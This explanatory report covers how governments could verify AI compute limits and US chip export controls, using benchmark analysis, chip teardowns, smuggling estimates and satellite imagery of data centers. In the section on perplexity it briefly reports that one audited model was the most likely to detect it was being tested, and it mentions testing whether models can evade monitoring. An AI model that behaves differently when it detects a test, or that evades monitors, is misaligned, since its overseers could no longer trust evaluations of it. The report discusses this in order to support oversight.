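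Tools can matter more. In July 2025 xAI reported that its Grok 4 model correctly answered 25.4 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With tools such as web search and code execution, it scored 38.6 percent, and a version that ran several copies in parallel scored 44.4 percent. These are the company's own figures, and a web search may sometimes find the answer itself.

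Both causes show up in test records, as longer answers, higher bills or logs of tool use. Neither breaches a limit on training. But if an agreement limited what AI systems can do, a company might break it with a software update.

Longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive, while the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For instance, a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. (That is a 750-fold drop, so the average hides large differences between tests.)

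The estimated 13-fold annual decline is in the cost of answers, not in the computation needed for training. That cost also depends on chip prices, on how efficiently companies run their models, and on competition. Developers can even make answers cheaper by using more computation for training. As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and producing one token takes 2 × N FLOP. A developer who halves N and triples D therefore halves the computation per token but uses 50 percent more for training.

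### Distillation and delayed release

Distillation can transfer much of a strong model's ability with very little computation. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. This raised its score on the same mathematics competition from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 30. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 10^19 FLOP at the speed assumed in the opening section, which is a ten-millionth of 10^26.

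The teacher's owner may notice an unusual volume of requests, and the student's answers may resemble the teacher's. A student rarely surpasses its teacher in every area, so distillation explains a lagging company's sudden progress better than it explains a world record, unless the teacher is secret too. Whether distillation breaches an agreement depends on the limit for further training and whether the teacher was lawful.

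A jump may also reflect only when a company releases a model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that it had unreleased models from August, September and November, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its internal index. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If Anthropic had released the November model then, outsiders would have seen a jump of 6.9 points, although the company had reached that score in steps.

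An old model should contain little information about recent events, unless the developer has updated it, and its files should have old dates. Releasing it late is probably lawful if the developer trained it before the agreement took effect. If the developer trained it afterward with more computation than the agreement allows, the release exposes a violation that monitors missed.

### When the test is at fault

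A model may score higher because it saw the test questions during training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) checked for this in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs. They gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76 percent for projects in the benchmark but 53 percent for projects outside it, which suggests that the models partly remembered the answers. Even if the model never saw the questions, a developer can overfit by adjusting it until it does well on a particular test but no better on similar ones. Neither practice breaches a limit on training, and in both cases the advantage should shrink on new questions of equal difficulty.

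An index can magnify such errors. Epoch's uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. For a single benchmark, the basic formula is

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Under this formula, going from 97 to 98 percent correct raises the estimate of ability about ten times as much as going from 50 to 51. A few leaked questions near the top of the scale could therefore look like a large advance, though combining many benchmarks dampens the effect.

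The ordinary uncertainty in these scores is also large compared with Anthropic's five-point gain. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Test settings also affect scores. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index but were three points apart on Anthropic's. For its index, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

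Fable 5.2's improvement was probably real, at least in part. Its pretraining loss was 0.237, down from 0.248 for Fable 5.1, and leaked benchmark questions would not explain that drop. But the lower loss doesn't show whether more computation or better methods produced the improvement.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI has proposed using a measure of this kind to pace AI development. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

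Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and said that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems fair for now, because nobody can breach a limit until it has a number.

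Perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling as easily as a benchmark does, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, which gives an early warning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and said a model at about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics.

Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and that companies could make it look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose models by their loss. Kaplan also objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. As evidence, Kaplan cites an audit of four recent Claude models in which the larger ones behaved better, though the largest was also the most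 likely to detect that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add broad capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first objection using 19 models whose parameters are public. Models with the same perplexity still gained 6.9 index points a year, about half the rate of the best public models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to improve everything else.

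### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose an agreement bans models that score above 140 on Anthropic's index, and governments flag any model with a loss below 0.89 in OpenAI's units. They would wrongly flag GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and miss o1 and o3, which scored 142.5 and 149. If the agreement limited loss itself, flagging GPT-4.5 would be correct, but the rule would ban the weaker model and allow the two stronger ones.

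Comparisons between companies would produce more false alarms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the figure depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and on what data it uses, so Anthropic's 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 are not on the same scale. OpenAI measures loss on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent steep fall in this loss is partly an artifact, but the blog doubts this. Ivanov's results for public models hardly changed with the kind of text.

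Small errors have also become harder to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An error of 0.01 equaled more than five months of progress at the old pace but equals only about three weeks at the new one.

Deliberate evasion would lead to missed violations. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks broad capability scores are harder to fake, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. That argument works for commercial models but not for a secret government model, which has no customers.

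### What would point to a hidden run

The easiest check is to test the old and new models again on unpublished questions, with the same tools and the same limit on computation per answer. If the gap between their scores disappears, it came from leaked questions, better tools or longer reasoning. If it remains, a secret training run is only one of several explanations.

The pattern of improvement narrows down the possible causes a little. A larger pretraining run should improve a model at almost everything, including recalling obscure facts. A model that is slow and expensive per token is also probably large. But a cheater could distill a large secret model into a small, fast one and release only that.

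The developer's records should be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. Developers save copies of a model during training. Evaluators could check the dates of these copies, repeat a short stretch of the training, and compare the declared runs with the time the company's chips were in use. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would leave about 29 days of use unexplained on the 100,000 chips described in the opening section. A late release, a better algorithm or a small distillation would not leave such a gap.

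Invented numbers can illustrate why records may matter more than test results. Suppose a government starts with a 5 percent suspicion of a hidden training run, and a surprising jump in performance is twice as likely after a hidden run as without one. The jump raises its suspicion to about 10 percent. If the jump holds up in a retest, which is also twice as likely after a hidden run, the suspicion rises to 17 percent. If the government then finds an unexplained gap in the records, and such a gap is eight times as likely after a hidden run, the suspicion rises to 63 percent, assuming the three signs are independent. Complete records might instead lower it from 17 percent to about 5 percent.

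All of this depends on the cheater showing its model to somebody. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's August model in December, and only because the company chose to publish the figures. If a government keeps its model secret, outsiders will see no jump to explain, and the missing chip time may be the only one of these signs they can still find.

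## Do Chinese chip advances show that export controls were evaded?

American officials have had to explain several surprising Chinese advances in computing, and some concluded that someone had evaded export controls. The United States had imposed these controls on its own. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the limits a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the controls are meant to keep China from modernizing its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies.

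China never agreed to the American export controls, so its government breaks no promise by getting around them. Chip sellers and others whom American law covers can still break the rules, though Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China. In this section, evasion means getting chips, or the means to make them, in violation of American rules. The reasoning from chip advances to evasion is still much the same as it would be under a slowdown agreement. An observer expects a rule to hold a rival below some level, sees the rival above it, and concludes that somebody broke the rule. But the rival may have found a lawful way around it, or the rule may have been weaker than the observer thought.

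### The phone that surprised Washington

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, began selling its Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the phone's main processor and that it was a "7-nanometer" class chip. US export controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips that advanced. Several members of Congress took the phone as a sign that SMIC had violated the controls.

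The most advanced factories print such fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. But a factory can reach 7 nanometers by using an older type of machine repeatedly on the same layer. One exposure can print lines about 80 nanometers apart. A second exposure, shifted by half that distance, adds lines between the first ones, which reduces the spacing to about 40 nanometers. Each extra exposure takes time, and it may be slightly misaligned, which causes more chips to fail.

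All of this was public. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had made its first 7-nanometer chips with the older machines in 2018, and SMIC had bought many such machines while it was allowed to. In 2022 TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin mining machine. Anyone who knew this had little reason to suspect a smuggled ASML machine.

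There was a good lawful explanation of how SMIC could make the chip, but SMIC may have broken a different rule by making it for Huawei. Since 2020, anyone who uses American equipment to make chips for Huawei has needed an American license, wherever the factory is, and SMIC uses such equipment. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official then in charge of export controls, told Congress that SMIC had potentially violated the law.

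Raimondo said in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that Huawei could make such chips in large numbers. This was a fair point, because one phone shows that a factory can make a working chip but not how many defective ones it has to discard. In late 2025 TechInsights found a newer Huawei phone chip made with a somewhat more advanced SMIC process, again apparently without extreme ultraviolet machines. The Bank of Finland review *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026) still described computing power in China as scarce in August 2026 because of the limits on chipmaking machines.

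### Taiwanese silicon in Huawei's AI processors

In 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had not been allowed to supply Huawei since September 2020. Until TechInsights made this finding, the Ascend processors had looked like further proof of what Chinese factories could do.

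This evidence also had a possible innocent explanation, since TSMC had lawfully made an earlier Ascend processor and Huawei had stockpiled chips before the cutoff. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule. But TSMC matched the die to one it had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods.

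The teardown showed who had made the die, and the order records ruled out that it came from old stock. Together they are strong evidence that export controls were evaded, although they don't establish who in the supply chain knew where the dies were going.

The number of Ascend dies Huawei got from TSMC matters for every later estimate of Chinese production. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei had them all. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the number of Ascend processors at about 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the later 910C. A 910C contains two dies, so these processors would need about 1.9 million. If the officials' figure is right, TSMC could have supplied nearly all of them. It probably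 didn't, because SMIC also makes Ascend dies and some of TSMC's must have been faulty or unused. But ChinaTalk counts every Ascend as domestically made, so its figure for domestic production may include many chips whose dies were obtained by evading export controls.

Observers suspected cheating when they saw the chip in the Mate 60 Pro, but it was made with a method that was already well known. They also mistook the Ascend for a purely domestic advance, although it was partly the result of a violation.

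### DeepSeek and the missing chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. R1 came out little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025). DeepSeek reported training V3 on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. Many people compared that figure with American companies' whole budgets, though it left out earlier research and experiments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said without giving evidence that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a chip the United States had barred from China.

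DeepSeek could have bought its H800s lawfully. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the 2022 rule, slowing its connections to other chips to stay within the limits, and could sell it there until October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in that time. DeepSeek's reported cluster was less than 2 percent of that total, and all 116,000 chips together could have completed V3's training, reported at 2.8 million chip-hours, in about a day.

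Egan considers DeepSeek's efficiency consistent with known trends, in which the computation needed for a given capability halves about every eight months and following another developer costs less than going first. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A company that easily got around the bans would have had less to complain about, though it would still have had a reason to call them a problem.

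More specific charges came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In November 2026, researchers said they could identify the kind of chip used to train a model whose parameters are public. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned chips* describes this as a "fingerprinting" technique. The researchers said it pointed to Blackwells, the generation after the H100, which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese customers.

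Even if the fingerprint correctly identifies the chip, the smuggling charge could be false. A Chinese company could have used Blackwells in a rented data center abroad, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Alibaba and ByteDance did with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. The technique also needs a known error rate, preferably from tests on models whose hardware is certain. The charge that R1 was too good to have been made with lawful chips was weak from the start, while the charge that DeepSeek later used restricted chips may well be true but remains unproven in public.

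### Five routes to computing power

ChinaTalk added up the computing power China had acquired by each route. It measured every chip in H100-equivalents, dividing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100.

| Route | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before the first rule (A100, MI250X) | 63,000 | 395,000 to 570,000, with the next row | Lawful |
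| Designed to fit a rule (A800, H800, H20, MI308X) | 400,000 | See above | Lawful when sold |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Partly disputed, because of Huawei |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Generally lawful until November 2026 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Evasion |

The total is about 2.8 million, roughly an eighth of the world's supply, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion article also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino instead estimated how much computing Chinese AI services would need and got nearly the same total. This agreement makes the total more credible, but it doesn't help much with the division among routes, since a chatbot needs the same computing whether the chips are smuggled or rented.

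Counting in H100 equivalents also hides differences between chips. An H20 counts as only about 15 percent of an H100, but according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 at inference. ChinaTalk also says that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using chips rented abroad for large training runs. That is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's report about Alibaba and ByteDance, because a developer can avoid those delays by sending the data abroad once and running the whole job there.

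Whether a chip in China is evidence of evasion can depend on when it was exported. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed license applications to sell H200-class chips to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review, so an H200 in Shanghai in 2025 was probably contraband, but one there now might have been exported under a license.

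*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies buy Blackwells through subsidiaries in other countries. The Commerce Department said in guidance on May 31 that there was no gap, because such sales had needed a license since November 2023. But a law firm's note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. A buyer in 2025 could therefore have broken the rule while believing that no such rule existed.

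Renting chips abroad was more clearly legal until recently. Carnegie wrote in May 2026 that such deals were "not clandestine or illicit", and gave the example of Tencent's $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip. On November 16 the Commerce Department began requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their users, and requiring additional licenses for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule took effect at once, but that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licenses. So for a while, even a recent delivery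 date won't be enough to show whether a sale was lawful.

### Why a wide range suits everybody

Researchers have to guess how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch thinks investigators plausibly found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median estimate of 25 percent. If every allegation were true, that range would put the real total between about 350,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

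It then lowers the total alleged, since some allegations are false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It combines the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The final estimate is 660,000 smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the lower end, smuggling is a secondary source of China's AI computing power, and most of it has already led to an indictment or an investigation. At the upper end, most of the AI computing power that China itself owns comes from smuggled chips.

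A single case can change these figures a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

Estimates of renting differ even more. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. King got the upper figure by subtracting chips that aren't for rent from the 20 million sold worldwide, so China could reach it only by renting practically everything available. King thinks the lower figure, which comes from reported deals, is probably close to the truth. The lower figure is also within ChinaTalk's range.

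Suppose a fingerprint correctly shows that a Chinese model ran on a restricted chip, and that the chip was either rented or smuggled. A crude first estimate of the chance that it was rented is the rented share of all rented and smuggled chips.

| Rented | Smuggled | Chance that the chip was rented |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (ChinaTalk, low) | 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high) | 27% |
| 1,026,000 (ChinaTalk, middle) | 660,000 (Epoch AI, middle) | 61% |
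| 1.8 million (ChinaTalk, high) | 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 86% |

An official who wants tougher enforcement can use the first row and a chip seller can use the last, since both rows stay within the published ranges. The starting probability is therefore in dispute before anyone looks at the evidence about a particular company.

Adding the routes together can also mislead. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's medians give 52 percent. The combined share is a useful measure of how far the controls fell short of their purpose, but a much weaker measure of cheating, because most of this access was lawful at the time.

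### The distillation charges

Distillation is another explanation American officials give for Chinese progress, and it doesn't require any extra chips. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

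In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Just Security interprets this as evidence that China's apparent efficiency gains didn't come from engineering alone.

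The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete, a US official said in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

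The private defense is the better one. Distillation is common and isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. Much of it was also done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including one in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train an Alibaba model. But publishing some experiments doesn't justify using thousands of fake accounts, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to avoid the companies' rules.

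Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of data doesn't show how much the American models' answers helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges had about 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. Even that small a share could matter, because a thousand well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. A better test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results, but only the developers can do that with their own models.

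American accusers also cite the same Chinese progress as evidence of both distillation and chip smuggling. If distillation explains most of that progress, smuggled chips explain less of it, and vice versa. Both charges can be true, but a good Chinese model shouldn't count in full as evidence for each.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A chip teardown can identify who made a chip and by what process. It can often rule out an official story, as it did when the Ascend turned out to contain TSMC's silicon. It can't show how many other such chips exist or what the manufacturer knew about the buyer. If a part was totally banned and never had a lawful buyer in China, one specimen would be enough to show a violation, but if the part was sold there before a cutoff, the investigator also needs a date or an order number.

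**Customs and sales records** are better for estimating quantities. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 make up well over a third of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. As with the plutonium at Tokai, the gap proves that the records are wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show where the material went. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

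Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared Malaysia as the destination of servers bound for another country. Matching serial numbers on the Malaysian import forms to machines in China would come close to proof. Purchase records are less conclusive. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports what the buyers obtained, but whether a sale was illegal also depends on the chip, the date and the seller.

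Official penalties are a poor substitute for such records. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about two weeks after a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the government has held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Whether a company is on the list is therefore weak evidence of whether it broke the rules.

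Performance figures are the weakest evidence about chips. They would establish evasion only if a model needed more computation than its developer could have obtained lawfully, and V3 needed far less than that. Suppose a model as good as R1 had a 90 percent chance of appearing if DeepSeek had smuggled chips and an 80 percent chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so someone who had put the chance of smuggling at 20 percent should raise it to 22 percent. A larger model would be more informative, but the lawful supply has also grown, so the threshold for suspicion is much higher in 2026 than it was for V3.

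## What can outsiders tell from a data center's buildings and power use?

A government that keeps its AI model secret still has to house, power and cool the chips, and outsiders can look for signs of all three. Buildings are the easiest to find, while a good enough measurement of electricity use might show what kind of work the chips are doing.

### What shows from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how an analyst recognizes a very large data center in ordinary satellite photographs. When each pixel covers half a meter of ground or less, most of these parts are visible:

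| Part | What it looks like | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | Many warehouses look the same |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and steel frames | It may be indoors, or supply a neighbor |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in rows beside the hall | They have few distinctive features |
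| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans on top | Nobody can see how fast the fans turn |
| Chillers | Boxes, some with grids of small fans | Water-cooled ones are usually indoors |

Photographs of a finished building don't show what type of chips are inside, how many there are, or what they are computing. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can be more useful, because the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the builders have planned. Once the site is running it changes little, and cars in the parking lot show only that people are working there.

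The study's author therefore thinks visible-light photographs are better for following construction than for watching a data center operate. The author also doubts that analysts could reliably use them to find even the largest data centers from scratch, because the buildings are so generic. Smaller ones may occupy part of an existing office or factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for hidden sites through other sources, such as local news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that sell specialized data center components.

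Infrared images might show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that takes infrared images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That should be enough to tell a warm hall from a cold one next to it. SatVu, which sells the images, expects them to help people track the growth of data centers, according to DataCentreNews UK. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves infrared to future research.

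### Ajman and Memphis

In October 2024 the data center company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It said work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground inside the site's outline.

A later announcement claimed more progress than images showed. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows large areas without foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists study acknowledges, and that could explain part of the discrepancy. Khazna had first said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 as the completion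 date for the first phase. The later date is more believable, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build.

A rival government that relied on Khazna's press releases would have believed the Emirates had a working 100-megawatt AI site by the fall of 2025, when the builders were apparently still putting on the roof. If an agreement had required countries to declare every operating site, leaving this one off the list would have looked like a breach, a false alarm that satellite images would have prevented.

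Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in breach of the company's permits, which covered 15 temporary turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. That July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

Counting worked well here because the permits limited the number of large objects standing outdoors, so nobody had to work out what the electricity was for. But a count at one site doesn't cover a company's other sites. A lawsuit over a power plant in Southaven, near Memphis, alleges that xAI lacked the necessary permits for 57 turbines powering its Memphis-area data centers, Bode reported on the news site Techdirt in July 2026. An analyst who checked only the original site in October would have concluded that xAI was complying.

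The Memphis site is also a test of how well outsiders can estimate power. The local utility had published a satellite image that marked a planned substation as 150 megawatts. A third substation looks about the same size, so the study estimated that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later announced a further 150 megawatts, which supported the estimate. The method worked because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation on the same site, which a secretive government would not do.

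Cooling equipment gives a less precise estimate of a site's power. Epoch AI counts the cooling towers and chillers, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to calculate how much power the site could use. For Colossus, this gave a wide range of 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the published figure of 300.

### From megawatts to computing power

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, a site estimated to draw 200 to 500 megawatts could run 200,000 to 500,000 of them. At the speed assumed in the opening section, the smaller number would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 14 days and the larger in about 6. The wide range hardly matters for a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run, because the site could easily break the limit at either end. If an agreement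 instead capped each site at 300 megawatts, the same estimate could not show whether the site was over the cap.

Computing power per megawatt rises as chips improve, so an estimate based on power use can become outdated. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for its computers. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power would grow about 4.5-fold while electricity use grew by two-thirds. An analyst who kept using the old ratio would estimate 332,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 and miss nearly two-thirds of the projected total.

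Epoch has not seen the chips, so it infers their number and type from its cooling model, regulatory filings and which chips were available. It calls its guess about who uses them "speculative". The estimate would be worse for a site in a country that publishes no such filings.

Electricity records can also help clear a site. At one kilowatt per chip and the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 70 gigawatt-hours. A data center that has used less than that since an agreement began can't have carried out the whole run on such chips. Epoch's projection for Omaha in 2028 works out to about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency the run would need only about 30 gigawatt-hours, so the analyst has to know how efficient the best available chips are. The records also have to be honest. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation,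 which limits its use against an uncooperative state.

### Lawful buildings that look suspicious

*How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim gave this range a 70 percent chance of being right and thought it was probably too low, since it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. Like data centers, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals use electricity steadily around the clock.

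Smaller clusters are much harder to find. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100s, and at that size they can be mistaken for hotels, supermarkets or cold-storage warehouses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, far too little to find from its electricity use.

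Warehouses are the easiest look-alike to rule out. They have big flat roofs like data centers, but they also have loading docks and trucks, and they don't need rows of cooling equipment.

**Cryptocurrency mines** are harder to tell apart from AI data centers, because they also run specialized chips at full power and give off a lot of heat. A mine has less need for backup generators, since an outage only costs it some income. But a secret training run could also do without them, because developers can restart it from a saved copy of the model.

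Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish data centers that run AI from ordinary cloud data centers, which run websites and business software.

**Idle halls** are built and equipped but not in use. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* reports that inland data centers from an earlier Chinese expansion stand idle. Joseph Webster, of the Atlantic Council, wrote in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) that many of China's AI data centers were reportedly unused. An analyst who assumed that every hall was full and busy would greatly overestimate China's computing power.

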